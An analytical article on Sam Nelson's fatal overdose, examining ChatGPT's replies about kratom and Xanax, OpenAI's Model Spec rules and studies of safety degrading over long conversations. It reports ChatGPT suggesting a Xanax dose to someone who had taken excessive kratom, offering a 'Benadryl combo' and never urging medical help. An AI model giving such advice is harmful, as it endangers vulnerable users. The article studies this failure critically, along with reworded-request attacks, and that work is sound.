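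Nelson was at home in San Jose for the summer. Earlier that month he had told his mother about his struggles with alcohol, and on Friday 30 May they went to a Kaiser Permanente clinic, where he had a health screening and received a phone number for booking a psychiatrist. That evening his mother took him to Panda Express, his favourite restaurant, and he then stayed up late playing video games, SFGATE reports.

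Nelson began his last conversation by asking about 7-OH. SFGATE gives the subject as "7-OH Consumption and Dosing". This may be a short title that ChatGPT generated automatically, rather than Nelson's own words, because it is capitalised like ChatGPT's titles and he did not type that way. The published excerpts do not include ChatGPT's answer. Nelson may have taken 7-OH that night, planned to, or only been curious.

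According to PPC Land's summary of the complaint, ChatGPT also told him earlier in the conversation that mixing sedatives and benzodiazepines to reach a nodding state is "how people stop breathing". Nodding is slang for drifting in and out of sleep on a drug, usually an opioid. The statement was correct, but PPC Land does not quote the message ChatGPT was answering, so it is unclear whether Nelson wanted to reach that state or ChatGPT raised it.

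A few minutes before 12:21, Nelson wrote that he had taken 15 grams of kratom. ChatGPT acknowledged that this was excessive and that he had developed a high tolerance. PPC Land reports the amount as 15 mg, which must be an error, because that much leaf powder would weigh less than a grain of rice and SFGATE, whose reporters read the logs, gives the amount in grams. Next to the opening question, "15mg" could suggest that Nelson had reported taking concentrated 7-OH, which no published message shows.

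### The question about nausea

Nelson asked, "Can xanax alleviate kratom induced nausea in small amounts?" He had already chosen the drug and the purpose, and the words "small amounts" suggest he was trying to be careful.

ChatGPT had already told Nelson on 17 May, in the long conversation that followed his reported overdose, that Xanax could reduce nausea from kratom. SFGATE does not say which of them brought up the idea. Later in that conversation, Nelson, who appeared to have taken the two drugs together, asked whether they could blur his vision. ChatGPT told him that he could have central nervous system depression, but also that what he felt was "normal under the influence of that combo" and should wear off.

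Nelson had already tried the combination, been reassured about a worrying symptom and recovered. That experience gave him a reason to discount a new warning two weeks later, whether or not the model could still access any of the earlier conversation.

### The warning and the condition about alcohol

ChatGPT began with the danger of the combination. It told Nelson to take Xanax only if "you haven't taken other depressants like alcohol".

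The condition was sensible because alcohol makes the mixture more dangerous, but it implied that Xanax on top of 15 grams of kratom was acceptable for someone who had not been drinking. Craig Smolin, the toxicologist SFGATE consulted, would not have recommended any dose. He is one expert answering a reporter's questions, but the boxed warnings on benzodiazepines and opioid medicines support his view.

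ChatGPT also did not check whether Nelson met the condition. It gave the condition and the dose in the same reply, so he received the dose whether or not he met it. It could have asked what he had drunk and waited for an answer before saying anything about Xanax. There was good reason to ask, because Nelson had discussed mixing Xanax and alcohol with it before, and its saved memory included a note about his use of several substances.

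Smolin told SFGATE that the death shows how AI fails to ask the follow-up questions that safe medical advice requires. He added that it "can't pick up on verbal cues or body language either". A nurse on the phone might have heard Nelson slurring his words. ChatGPT had only what he typed, so it needed to ask more questions than a nurse would.

### The suggested dose

Nelson had asked only about nausea, but ChatGPT gave him a second reason to take Xanax by telling him it could "smooth out the tail end of the high".

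The claim that Xanax might help with nausea had some basis. Doctors sometimes give benzodiazepines, along with other medicines, to people who feel sick from anxiety before chemotherapy. Those patients are under medical care, and their doctors know what else they have taken.

Under the words "Your Best Move Right Now", ChatGPT suggested that Nelson sip cold lemon water and lie down propped up. It also told him to "use" 0.25 to 0.5 mg of Xanax, but "only if symptoms feel intense or you're anxious". That is the usual starting dose for anxiety and is modest for a healthy adult who has taken nothing else, so the suggestion probably looked cautious. In February, ChatGPT had told him to stay under half a milligram when combining Xanax with cannabis, so what he had taken on the night of 31 May probably had little effect on the figure.

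ChatGPT's advice on when to take the Xanax was worse than its advice on how much. It gave intense symptoms as a reason to take the drug, although intense symptoms after a large dose of kratom are a reason to avoid another depressant and get help. It also gave anxiety as a reason, and Nelson, who lived with anxiety, could have met that condition on most nights.

The amount may also have been too small for him to feel. He had reported a tolerance to Xanax, and two weeks earlier his friend had told ChatGPT that he had taken 185 tablets. Someone used to much larger amounts might take the suggested dose, feel little and take more. No published evidence shows whether Nelson did so.

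### Nausea, rest and the offer to "troubleshoot"

The Alaska Department of Health lists nausea and vomiting among the short-term effects of kratom, along with a higher risk of overdose when people mix it with other substances. ChatGPT could reasonably have mentioned that kratom often causes nausea, which alone did not show that Nelson's breathing was failing. But he had taken an amount that ChatGPT described as excessive, and he proposed adding a sedative, which would make vomiting more dangerous. Drinking also causes nausea, so his nausea was another reason to ask about alcohol.

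The complaint also lists blurred vision and hiccups, which PPC Land reports as signs that Nelson was getting worse on the day he died. SFGATE mentions neither in its account of that night and reports the blurred vision only for 17 May. Without the full log, it is impossible to tell when Nelson reported the hiccups or whether his vision blurred on both occasions. The parents' lawyers say these symptoms can indicate shallow breathing. Hiccups are weak evidence of that because they often follow a meal or a few drinks. Blurred vision after so much kratom would have been more worrying, and if Nelson reported it that night, ChatGPT had a much clearer reason to tell him to get help.

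It is reasonable to advise someone who feels sick to lie propped up, and the position may slightly reduce the risk of choking. According to Tech Justice Law, one of the groups representing the parents, ChatGPT also encouraged Nelson to go to a "dark, quiet room". But someone who has taken depressants needs another person nearby to notice if their breathing slows. When Turner-Scott went to Nelson's room at about 1:45 p.m., more than thirteen hours after his question, she assumed he was still asleep.

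ChatGPT ended by offering to "troubleshoot further (Benadryl combo, timing, food intake, etc.)" if he was still nauseous after an hour. Benadryl (diphenhydramine) is also sedating, so adding it could have made him harder to wake. Waiting an hour was also a problem, because alprazolam usually reaches its highest level in the blood one to two hours after someone swallows it. He might have been most sedated just when he was supposed to report back, and if he had fallen asleep, he could not have told ChatGPT that anything was wrong.

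In its last sentence, ChatGPT asked Nelson to describe his symptoms and how intense the nausea was. Those were useful questions, but it asked them after telling him the dose, and they did not cover alcohol, 7-OH or his breathing.

ChatGPT did not advise Nelson to seek urgent medical attention at any point on 31 May, according to Gizmodo's account of the complaint. It had done so immediately on 17 May, when the friend's message described an overdose emergency. This time Nelson described his problem as a minor discomfort with a possible remedy, and ChatGPT largely accepted that description.

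OpenAI declined to give SFGATE on-record answers to detailed questions about the logs. Its spokesperson Kayla Wood said its models are designed to give factual information, refuse or safely handle harmful requests, and encourage people to seek real-world support. In the published parts of this reply, ChatGPT gave some accurate information about the danger, but it also suggested a dose and did not direct Nelson to anyone who could help him.

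### Whether the conversation continued

SFGATE says ChatGPT signed off with the offer to troubleshoot, which PPC Land calls the "final relevant response". Neither account says whether Nelson replied.

The other time given for his last exchange, around 3 a.m., may refer to the same messages, because 12:21 a.m. in California is 3:21 a.m. in New York and a log's time stamps can use either time zone. If the times refer to different exchanges, Nelson was still writing to ChatGPT more than two and a half hours after he asked about Xanax, and the messages from that period could considerably change this account of the conversation.

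### Whether he told ChatGPT that he had been drinking

It is not publicly known whether Nelson told ChatGPT that he had been drinking that night. Harrison Dupré writes that Nelson asked about Xanax "after drinking and consuming a high dose of kratom", but this doesn't show that he mentioned the drinking to ChatGPT. SFGATE quotes no message from him about alcohol that night.

ChatGPT's wording suggests that Nelson had not mentioned drinking, since "if you haven't taken" alcohol would be an odd way to begin a reply to someone who had just reported several drinks. This is only weak evidence, because language models sometimes overlook what a user has already told them. The complete log would show what he wrote.

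How serious ChatGPT's mistake was depends on whether Nelson had mentioned drinking. If he had, ChatGPT suggested Xanax after being told that he did not meet the condition it had set. If he had not, its mistake was failing to ask. He might have kept quiet because he was embarrassed or didn't think a few drinks earlier in the evening counted.

### How lawyers and reporters describe the reply

CBS News reported that, according to the lawsuit, ChatGPT told Nelson it was safe to take kratom with Xanax. IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT Told a 19-Year-Old How to Mix Drugs* states this as fact, and Mathrubhumi reported similar testimony to Congress from Turner-Scott. ChatGPT did not call the combination safe in any of the passages quoted from that night.

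Nelson could still have understood the reply that way. A warning followed by a small, precise dose can look like an explanation of how to avoid the danger, especially when the dose is part of the "best move". ChatGPT gave him a false sense of safety, which is also how his mother described its influence to SFGATE.

*California Suit Claims OpenAI Chatbot Gave Advice That Led to Fatal Overdose* (Insurance Journal, 2026) reports the parents' claim that ChatGPT encouraged Nelson to take Xanax for nausea caused by kratom, which is closer to the text. Bloomberg Law quotes the complaint's phrase "actively recommended", which is also a fair description of how ChatGPT presented the dose, since it told him to "use" it. Neither description mentions that ChatGPT told him not to take Xanax if he had been drinking.

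Tech Justice Law goes further and calls the dose "unprompted and lethal". Nelson brought up Xanax himself that night and asked about small amounts, but he did not ask for a figure, and ChatGPT volunteered one. The lawyers might have a stronger argument if the full log of the 17 May conversation shows that ChatGPT was the first to suggest Xanax for his nausea. "Lethal" is misleading because half a milligram of Xanax would not normally kill a healthy adult who had taken nothing else, and the danger came from combining it with what Nelson had already taken.

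Matthew Bergman, another of the parents' lawyers, said in the same press release that ChatGPT recommended the drugs without "even the most basic warning that the mix could be fatal". The reply did contain a warning, but the published excerpts support him if he meant only that it did not mention death. Android Authority reports that ChatGPT warned against adding alcohol but, according to the lawsuit, did not mention the risk of death.

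The complaint's quotation about "how people stop breathing" complicates even this narrower claim. The lawyers use it to show that ChatGPT contradicted itself within a single conversation, and it is good evidence of that, but it also shows that ChatGPT had warned Nelson about a fatal danger shortly before. The lawyers could reasonably respond that the warning concerned sedatives and benzodiazepines, and that Nelson may not have realised kratom posed a similar risk. Even if he did, the later dose made the earlier warning seem less serious.

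The complaint also objects that ChatGPT did not tell Nelson the combination "would likely kill him", as quoted by Engadget. That warning would have overstated the risk of taking kratom with a small dose of Xanax, a mixture he had apparently survived two weeks earlier. ChatGPT should have told him plainly that the mixture could kill him.

The lawyers and some reporters also say that ChatGPT advised him to take Benadryl. In the passage that SFGATE quotes, it only offered to discuss a "Benadryl combo" later, which was still irresponsible. Press accounts of the toxicology report do not mention diphenhydramine, the active ingredient in Benadryl.

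### Whether he followed the advice

SFGATE says Nelson did not follow ChatGPT's advice, because the toxicology report found alcohol in his blood. The complaint, as quoted by Engadget, says he died following the "exact medical advice GPT-4o had provided and approved". Each account leaves out part of ChatGPT's reply. Nelson combined Xanax with kratom, which ChatGPT had suggested, but he also had alcohol in his body, which it had told him to avoid.

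Supporting the complaint's word "exact" also requires evidence of how much Xanax he took and when, which press accounts do not include. He might have taken some before he asked the question. In that case the reply did not cause him to take that dose, although better advice might still have led him to get help. He might also have followed the suggestion at first and taken more later.

SFGATE's conclusion is correct about the alcohol but gives ChatGPT too much credit. If Nelson had already been drinking, he could follow the advice only by skipping the Xanax. ChatGPT should not have relied on him to notice the condition about alcohol and apply it to himself while he was drunk, nauseous and looking at a recommended dose. If he started drinking only after reading the reply, he ignored a clear warning. His blood alcohol level cannot show which happened.

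## What OpenAI told and trained its models to do with drug questions

By the time ChatGPT suggested a dose of Xanax to Nelson, OpenAI had published rules telling its models to avoid advice that could cause immediate physical harm if it was wrong. SFGATE reported that ChatGPT's answers about drugs broke the company's rules, while Nelson's parents argue that the answers resulted from the rules. Their complaint, quoted by Gizmodo, states that Nelson died by taking "the medical advice ChatGPT was programmed to provide". The text of the rules mostly supports SFGATE's account, but written rules only indirectly affect what a model generates.

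### How written rules become answers

OpenAI cannot type a rule into a language model the way a programmer types one into ordinary software, so it relies mainly on training.

One of the main training methods is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of replies to the same message and choose the better one. OpenAI uses those choices to train a second model, called a reward model, to score replies. In the usual formula, the chance that a person prefers reply A to reply B is 1 / (1 + e^−d), where d is A's score minus B's. If the scores are equal, the chance is 50%, and if A leads by two points, it is about 88%. The chatbot then generates many replies, and the training software adjusts it to make high-scoring ones more likely.

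Written guidelines matter partly because the human raters follow them. OpenAI intended the Model Spec, its public document on how its models should behave, to be used this way, according to *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024). The company also planned to explore how far models could learn directly from the document. Interconnects' *OpenAI’s Model (behavior) Spec, RLHF transparency, personalization questions* compares this idea to Constitutional AI, a method in which OpenAI's rival Anthropic uses written principles to guide the creation of training examples.

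Refusal training applies similar methods to forbidden requests. In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI described using a model with a written rubric to sort replies into types, such as polite refusals, evasive refusals and replies with forbidden content. It rewarded GPT-4 for refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 was 82% less likely than its predecessor to respond to requests for forbidden content, though it still sometimes did.

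The training examples cover only a small share of what users write, so the model has to generalise from them. A rater without medical training may prefer a friendly, well-organised answer with a modest dose to a blunt warning, and the reward model would then learn that preference. Nelson's last question looked ordinary unless the model connected it to the kratom he had mentioned earlier.

Filters outside the model can catch a bad reply that training failed to prevent, but only if they can detect it. The moderation tool that OpenAI offers to other companies has categories for self-harm, violence and instructions for illicit acts, among others, but none specifically for unsafe medical advice. It is not publicly known which filters ran on Nelson's conversations.

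### The May 2024 rules on drugs and health

OpenAI published the first draft of its *Model Spec* on 8 May 2024, five days before it released GPT-4o. The document sets out broad objectives, firm rules, and defaults that users can override, unlike the rules. None of the firm rules is specifically about recreational drugs. The closest bans promoting or facilitating illegal activity, which would cover taking Xanax without a prescription but hardly fits kratom, which shops sold openly.

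On health questions, the model should by default "equip the user with information without providing regulated advice", keep any disclaimer short and recommend a professional where appropriate. In OpenAI's example, a user gets dizzy when standing up. The approved reply explains a common cause and when to see a doctor, while the rejected reply just gives a diagnosis.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2024) covers drug use with a different default, "Don't try to change anyone's mind", under which models should "inform, not influence". In one example, a user asks whether it is bad to take fentanyl twice a week. In the approved answer, the model warns about overdose and addiction, adds that even small amounts can be dangerous, and suggests a healthcare provider or a local support group. OpenAI marks as wrong an answer that begins with an apology and the words "I cannot in good conscience endorse or encourage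 the use of fentanyl". Both answers describe the danger, but the rejected one adds moral disapproval and doesn't suggest treatment.

### Whether those rules caused the answers

According to PPC Land, the complaint treats the "inform, not influence" passage as a ban on persuading people not to use drugs. The heading supports that reading, and a model trained to avoid influencing people could plausibly become reluctant to tell a user to stop. But while the rules discouraged lecturing, they left the model free to explain why a drug was dangerous and recommend treatment. The approved fentanyl answer gives the user several reasons to stop and suggests where to get help. OpenAI also compared the model to a high-integrity employee who "suggests a course correction" when a manager asks for something misguided, and applied that comparison to cases where information alone might influence someone.

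The complaint also objects that OpenAI told the model not to seem "preachy". In the Spec, that word appears in an instruction about how to word refusals on any subject, so OpenAI expected the model to refuse some requests.

Another allegation is that OpenAI programmed ChatGPT not to shut down conversations about drugs. The Spec contains an instruction that the model "should not change or quit the conversation", but this is part of the guidance on mental health and is meant to keep the model from abandoning someone in distress. That guidance better supports the case brought by the parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide. Futurism reports that their amended lawsuit cites documents in which OpenAI, into 2024, had ChatGPT refuse to answer questions about self-harm. The May 2024 Spec instructed it to engage with users who asked such questions instead.

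It is less clear that OpenAI removed a fixed refusal for drug questions. ChatGPT refused Nelson in November 2023 and April 2024 but was giving practical answers by December, which fits the complaint's account. The May 2024 Spec contains no general instruction to refuse drug questions, but it was the first version, so outsiders cannot compare it with an earlier one. The refusals may also have come from training rather than from what PPC Land calls "hard-coded" policies. If so, ChatGPT might have answered a differently worded question even then. OpenAI's internal instructions to raters from 2023 would be much better evidence.

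The published text is also unlikely to have shaped GPT-4o at its release. OpenAI wrote in the Spec that it had "not yet used the Model Spec in its current form", although parts came from documents it had already used for RLHF. GPT-4o came out five days after the Spec, too soon for OpenAI to have trained it on the new text. The model may still have learned from older guidance with similar content, and OpenAI kept updating it over the following year. By February 2025, OpenAI was training its models to follow the Spec. The model that answered Nelson in May 2025 had probably received some of that training, but OpenAI had rewritten the rules by then.

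### The rules in force when Nelson died

OpenAI (2025) published a much longer Spec on 12 February 2025. It kept the fentanyl example but put it under a new principle that the model should briefly and respectfully point out when a conversation seems to conflict with the user's long-term goals, and then respect the user's decision. OpenAI also gave "incorrect medication dosages" as an example of a harmful error.

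The "Stay in bounds" chapter of the Model Spec set out when the model should refuse or take extra care. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* says the chapter is meant to be comprehensive. Several of its rules apply to answers Nelson received in May 2025.

| Rule in the February 2025 Spec | Reply to Nelson |
|---|---|
| Avoid advice that could cause immediate physical harm if it is wrong | The suggested dose of Xanax on 31 May |
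| Leave out detailed instructions and calculations that could increase the risk of harm | Amounts of cough syrup based on his weight |
| Do not encourage illicit behaviour or improve a user's plans for it | Tips on making one Xanax tablet feel stronger, if he had no prescription |
| Give health information without definitive advice that a licensed professional should give | The kratom "tolerance reset" and the recommendation of phenibut |

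OpenAI classed the first three as platform rules, which neither users nor the companies building on its models can override.

ChatGPT's reply of 31 May is the clearest violation of OpenAI's guidance. In such situations, OpenAI wanted the model to admit its lack of expertise, suggest safety precautions and give only generic advice. ChatGPT warned Nelson but also gave him a specific dose of a specific drug. It also suggested Xanax if he was anxious, although OpenAI's mental health guidance was that models should not recommend particular medications.

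Other instructions in the same document favoured answering. The model was to assume good intentions, refuse only when a rule required it, and never ask about a user's intent to decide whether to refuse. The last instruction would have barred it from asking Nelson why he wanted to know a lethal dose in order to decide whether to answer, but not from asking whether he had been drinking, which is a question about his condition. A separate guideline recommended clarifying questions when a wrong assumption would have serious consequences.

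OpenAI also accepted that users could sometimes get information by rewording a request. In its shoplifting example, the model should refuse to help a thief but can tell a shopkeeper which methods to look out for, even though a thief could pose as a shopkeeper. OpenAI called this human misuse rather than a fault in the AI. That reasoning doesn't fit Nelson's reworded questions well, because he was the person the answers could hurt.

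OpenAI (2025) issued a further version of the Spec on 11 April, seven weeks before Nelson died. The dates do not show which version OpenAI had used to train the model he was talking to. In February, the company had acknowledged that its models in public use "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec, so it knew that some answers would break its rules.

SFGATE was right about the main answers from May 2025. The December 2024 reply on the "pros" and "cons" of using one drug to come down from another is harder to judge, because only the looser May 2024 text existed then and press accounts do not name the drugs. The parents can still argue that OpenAI's general preference for answering over refusing affected its training, but none of the published rules called for a Xanax dose or "full trippy mode".

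### The usage policies on tailored medical advice

OpenAI also publishes usage policies for the people and companies that use its products. In early 2025, these policies prohibited companies building on OpenAI's models from providing tailored medical advice without review by a qualified professional and a disclosure about the use of AI. In October 2025, OpenAI moved a similar restriction into a single list of rules for all users. Some people thought this meant ChatGPT would stop discussing health, but OpenAI said ChatGPT's behaviour had not changed.

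Bloomberg Law quotes the complaint's description of the advice as "granular" and "personally-tailored". A company that built an app to give such advice without professional review would have violated the policy. But the policy did not directly govern ChatGPT's own replies, so it is weak evidence of what OpenAI trained the model to do. It is better evidence that OpenAI knew tailored medical advice could be dangerous.

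### The release and testing of GPT-4o

The parents also blame the speed of GPT-4o's release. According to PPC Land, they allege that OpenAI had planned to launch the model later in 2024, but that chief executive Sam Altman moved the date up to 13 May to beat a Google announcement by a day. They allege that this cut months of planned safety testing to about a week, and that Altman overruled staff who wanted more time for red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to get harmful replies from a model.

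Evidence for the one-week figure predates the lawsuit. In July 2024, the Washington Post quoted an unnamed employee who said that OpenAI had planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe. "We basically failed at the process," the employee said. A member of the preparedness team, which tests OpenAI's models for catastrophic risks, told the newspaper that a week had been enough to complete the tests, but conceded that the schedule was "squeezed" and "not the best way to do it". An OpenAI spokesperson denied that the company had cut corners on safety but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

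According to OpenAI's August 2024 safety report on GPT-4o, more than 100 outside testers worked on versions of the model from early March to late June. Some of that work therefore came after the public release.

The compressed week of testing was meant to cover risks such as help with biological weapons and cyberattacks. More time for those tests would probably not have revealed how ChatGPT would answer a teenager who asked about drugs for months. The parents also need to connect a rushed launch to replies ChatGPT gave a year later, after OpenAI had updated the model several times.

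They cite several departures from OpenAI as further evidence. Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, resigned the day after the launch. Jan Leike, who helped lead a team working on controlling future AI systems, left a few days later and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". That is good evidence of a serious dispute over safety at the company, but not of a particular fault in GPT-4o. The complaint also quotes William Saunders, a research engineer, on "rushed and not very solid" safety work. Saunders left OpenAI in February 2024, three months before the launch.

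An amended complaint from another ChatGPT user, Jacob Irwin, also alleges that Altman bypassed safety protocols to speed up the release (Tech Justice Law, 2025). One of the Nelson family's lawyers repeats the accusation in Tech Justice Law's press release. Its appearance in both cases adds little support, because neither statement is independent evidence of what happened inside OpenAI.

### The move to safe completions

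Ten weeks after Nelson's death, OpenAI released GPT-5 and announced a new way of training models to handle risky questions, which it calls safe completions. Refusal training had taught models to judge the request and either answer or decline. OpenAI's paper *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) argues that refusal training works badly when the user's intent is unclear. A model may mistake a dangerous request for an innocent one and give full details, or make the opposite mistake and give no help.

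The new method judges the safety of the answer. During training, each reply gets one score for safety and another for helpfulness, and the software multiplies them. In a hypothetical example where both scores run from 0 to 1, a detailed answer that scores 0 for safety and 0.9 for helpfulness gets a combined score of 0. A bare refusal that scores 1 for safety and 0.2 for helpfulness gets 0.2. A reply that explains the danger and suggests something safer might score 1 and 0.7, for a combined 0.7. The model therefore learns to give as much help as the safety policy allows.

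OpenAI compared GPT-5 with o3, an earlier model that it had trained to refuse. It also ran a controlled experiment on two models that differed mainly in their safety training. The experiment is better evidence because GPT-5 and o3 differ in many other ways. In both comparisons, safe completions made answers to ambiguous requests safer and more helpful, and the remaining failures were less severe. OpenAI ran these tests itself. The paper's main examples of ambiguous requests come from fields such as biology and computer security, where the usual worry is that a user will harm someone else.

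The method should make it harder to get a dangerous answer by rewording a question, since a Xanax dose is equally risky whether the user asks about "small amounts" or poses a hypothetical. But the result still depends on the grader, which could score ChatGPT's last reply to Nelson as cautious if it assessed only the small dose of Xanax and not the kratom.

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when GPT-5 came out, restored it within days for paying customers after users complained, and retired it in February 2026.

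### How current models are meant to answer

OpenAI released another version of the Spec on 27 October 2025 that kept the general goal of preventing serious harm to users (OpenAI, 2025). The main changes that autumn concerned mental health, including new guidance on delusions, mania and emotional reliance on the chatbot.

OpenAI reported in October 2025 that it had worked with more than 170 mental health experts and reduced unsatisfactory replies in sensitive conversations by 65 to 80%. Those figures cover psychosis, suicide and emotional reliance, so they are weak evidence of how well ChatGPT handles drug combinations. According to IBTimes UK, OpenAI said in its response to the Nelson lawsuit that it had strengthened its safeguards with input from clinicians.

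The current Spec dates from 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that more capable models need good judgment in situations their instructions do not cover. The new Spec has five underlying values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that minimising harm includes respecting firm safety boundaries and considering the foreseeable consequences of the model's actions. Care includes paying attention to people's circumstances and following relevant professional norms.

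A new passage covers how the model should use earlier conversations and saved memories to understand what a user wants. ChatGPT had notes on both Nelson's substance abuse and his interest in drugs. Under the new values, the notes on his substance abuse should make a model more careful. But if a model treated his interest in drugs as just another preference, it could become more willing to help him take drugs.

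In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) found the new document similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. His main criticism is that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. Nelson's question was a difficult case because it seemed harmless on its own.

OpenAI's current principles imply fairly clearly how the model should answer that question. It should tell him plainly not to take Xanax on top of kratom, and it should not give a dose. It should ask what else he has taken and how he is breathing, and tell him when to call 911. It could still suggest sips of water for the nausea.

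When OpenAI published the new Spec, it acknowledged that its current models do not yet fully meet it and said it was exploring new training methods, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese report that cites Reuters.

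## How long conversations and saved memory can weaken safeguards

The text a model responds to grows with every message in a chat, although the model's training does not change. In Nelson's longest conversations, hours of talk about drugs could affect each new answer. ChatGPT's saved memory could also add notes about him to a new chat.

About three months after Nelson died, OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges, and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. Its example was a user who mentions suicide and gets the number of a crisis line, but many messages later gets an answer that goes against those safeguards. OpenAI did not mention drugs, or say how often this happened or when it had found out.

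### How earlier messages affect later replies

ChatGPT generates each reply by continuing the text of the conversation, which includes its own earlier replies. After ten friendly answers about drugs, another friendly answer is therefore more likely than a sudden refusal. Refusal training counteracts this tendency, but if most of its examples are short, it may have less effect in a conversation that has run for hours.

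A user's instructions also stay in the text. Nelson's request on 17 May that ChatGPT leave out the dangers could affect every later reply in the conversation, and so could ChatGPT's own claim that Xanax might ease nausea from kratom.

During the cough syrup conversation, ChatGPT said it was basing its approval of Nelson's plan on "everything you've told me over the last 9 hours". The model could have generated that phrase from the last few messages, so it doesn't prove that all nine hours were still available to the model.

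### Experiments on longer conversations

Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, tested what happens when a model receives instructions in pieces. They split the instructions for six kinds of task, such as writing computer code, into fragments, and a simulated user revealed at most one fragment per message. In one maths problem, for example, the first message asked only when Jay would be ready for a snowball fight, and later messages gave the numbers.

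Across more than 200,000 simulated conversations, 15 models scored about 90% on average when they got the whole instruction at once and 65% when they got it in pieces. The paper's abstract puts the average drop at 39%, which is more than those two scores imply. The models' best attempts were only slightly worse, but their results varied much more between attempts. The models guessed at missing details, answered too early and then relied on their own wrong answers. This happened even in conversations with only two user messages.

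On Nelson's last night, ChatGPT also got the facts in pieces and suggested a dose before it had all of them. But Laban and colleagues measured whether models completed ordinary tasks, so their figures don't measure how often a long conversation leads to dangerous advice.

Researchers disagree about the cause. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) attributes the drop mainly to models misreading what the user wants, and reports that performance recovered substantially when software rewrote the user's messages to make the intention clearer. In *Found in Conversation* (2026), Chen, Wu and Leskovec trained small models to handle a request given in pieces as they would handle the complete one. Those models regained 92 to 100% of their single-message performance, so better training can fix much of the problem, at least for ordinary tasks.

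*TAF-MED* (Jamil and Schmitt, 2026) reports the experiment closest to Nelson's case. The researchers prepared 500 scenarios with the help of language models and physicians. In each, a user describes a serious illness, says they plan to treat it without a doctor and asks for advice on medication. The user then pursues the same aim in two more messages with different wording, for example as a hypothetical question or a question about someone else. The researchers ran every scenario on eight models, producing 4,000 conversations.

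The models gave unsafe guidance in 26.4% of first replies, 63.0% of second replies and 53.1% of third replies. Of the conversations that began with a safe reply, 61.4% later contained an unsafe one. Grok 4.3 had the lowest rate, at 24.4%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro the highest, at 96.2%. A warning did not make a reply safe if the reply also gave advice the user could act on. ChatGPT's last reply to Nelson would probably have counted as unsafe by that standard.

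A version of GPT-4o labelled the replies as safe or unsafe. Two physicians checked 400 of the conversations, and the model's labels matched their agreed judgment 94.3% of the time. The wording of the later messages may explain part of the increase after the first reply, because a general question about what doctors prescribe invites an answer even in a new chat.

Three messages and their replies fit easily into any current context window, so the earlier refusal was still in the text when these failures happened. Nelson got the February 2025 advice on Xanax and cannabis after a short exchange in which he described the amount in milder terms. Jamil and Schmitt's results fit that exchange better than OpenAI's August statement, which SFGATE raised as a possible explanation.

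*Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) used 50 random variations of its long conversations and found that a safe first reply did not reliably predict what a model would do later. In *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability* (2026), models became less committed to their initial medical judgment when users kept raising alternatives. *The Slow Drift of Support* (2026) used simulated mental health patients and describes a risk that builds gradually through reassurance, without any single obvious violation. In Nelson's cough syrup conversation, by contrast, several replies were clearly unsafe on their own.

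### How much of a conversation fitted in the window

OpenAI measures the context window in tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. A token is about three-quarters of an English word. An early 2024 version of OpenAI's *Pricing* page lists windows of about 8,000 tokens for free accounts, 32,000 for the paid Plus plan and 128,000 for Enterprise customers. A copy from August 2025 still lists 8,000 for free accounts. Press accounts do not specify which plan Nelson had.

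Suppose his 1,400 messages a month averaged 30 tokens and ChatGPT's replies averaged 300 tokens, or about 225 words. Each exchange would take up 330 tokens, and a month of them would take up 462,000. If he had written everything in one chat, the windows would have held the following amounts.

| Plan | Window in tokens | Messages with replies that fit | Time at his average rate |
|---|---|---|---|
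| Free | 8,000 | 24 | About half a day |
| Plus | 32,000 | 97 | About two days |
| Enterprise | 128,000 | 388 | About eight days |

The real numbers would be lower, because hidden instructions and saved notes also take up space. If ChatGPT's replies were twice as long, about half as many would fit.

In a ten-hour conversation with one message every five minutes, Nelson would have sent 120 messages, and the text would have totaled 39,600 tokens. A free account would have kept only the last 24 exchanges, while a Plus account would have lost roughly the first 23. At one message every ten minutes, the whole conversation would have fit in a Plus account's context window, but a free account would still have lost more than half of it.

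If Nelson was using a free account, ChatGPT's first warning on 17 May had probably dropped out of the context window long before the conversation ended, but it may have stayed there throughout if he was paying for Plus.

The limited context window is a poor explanation for the advice Nelson got on his last night, because ChatGPT warned him about the drug combination and then suggested a dose in the same reply. The warning was still in the model's context when it generated the dose.

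### What saved memory added

Saved memory works across conversations, unlike the context window. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, the feature launched in April 2024 and at first saved notes mainly in response to strong cues, such as a request to remember a trip. In April 2025, OpenAI also let ChatGPT draw on a user's past chats without such a request.

Nelson's parents allege that ChatGPT recorded that he had a "severe" substance use disorder and used this to personalise its drug advice, PPC Land reports. ABA Journal's *Parents accuse ChatGPT of assisting in son's drug-induced death* also reports the allegation that ChatGPT stored background on his substance abuse. Gizmodo quotes a note with the word "major", so "severe" may come from a different note or from the lawyers.

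The model treats a saved note about a drug problem as more text, so the note makes answers safer only if OpenAI has trained the model to respond to it with more caution. OpenAI lists three aims for good memory, none of them specifically about safety: carrying useful context forward, following the user's preferences and staying up to date. A model that learned mainly to personalise its answers could use a note about heavy drug use to adjust its advice for a high tolerance.

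Long conversations or saved memory plausibly weakened ChatGPT's safeguards in Nelson's case, but the published excerpts do not prove it. In May 2025, ChatGPT tailored its answers about Xanax and cough syrup to his weight and tolerance. Those details could have come from saved notes, his past chats or something he had typed a few minutes earlier.

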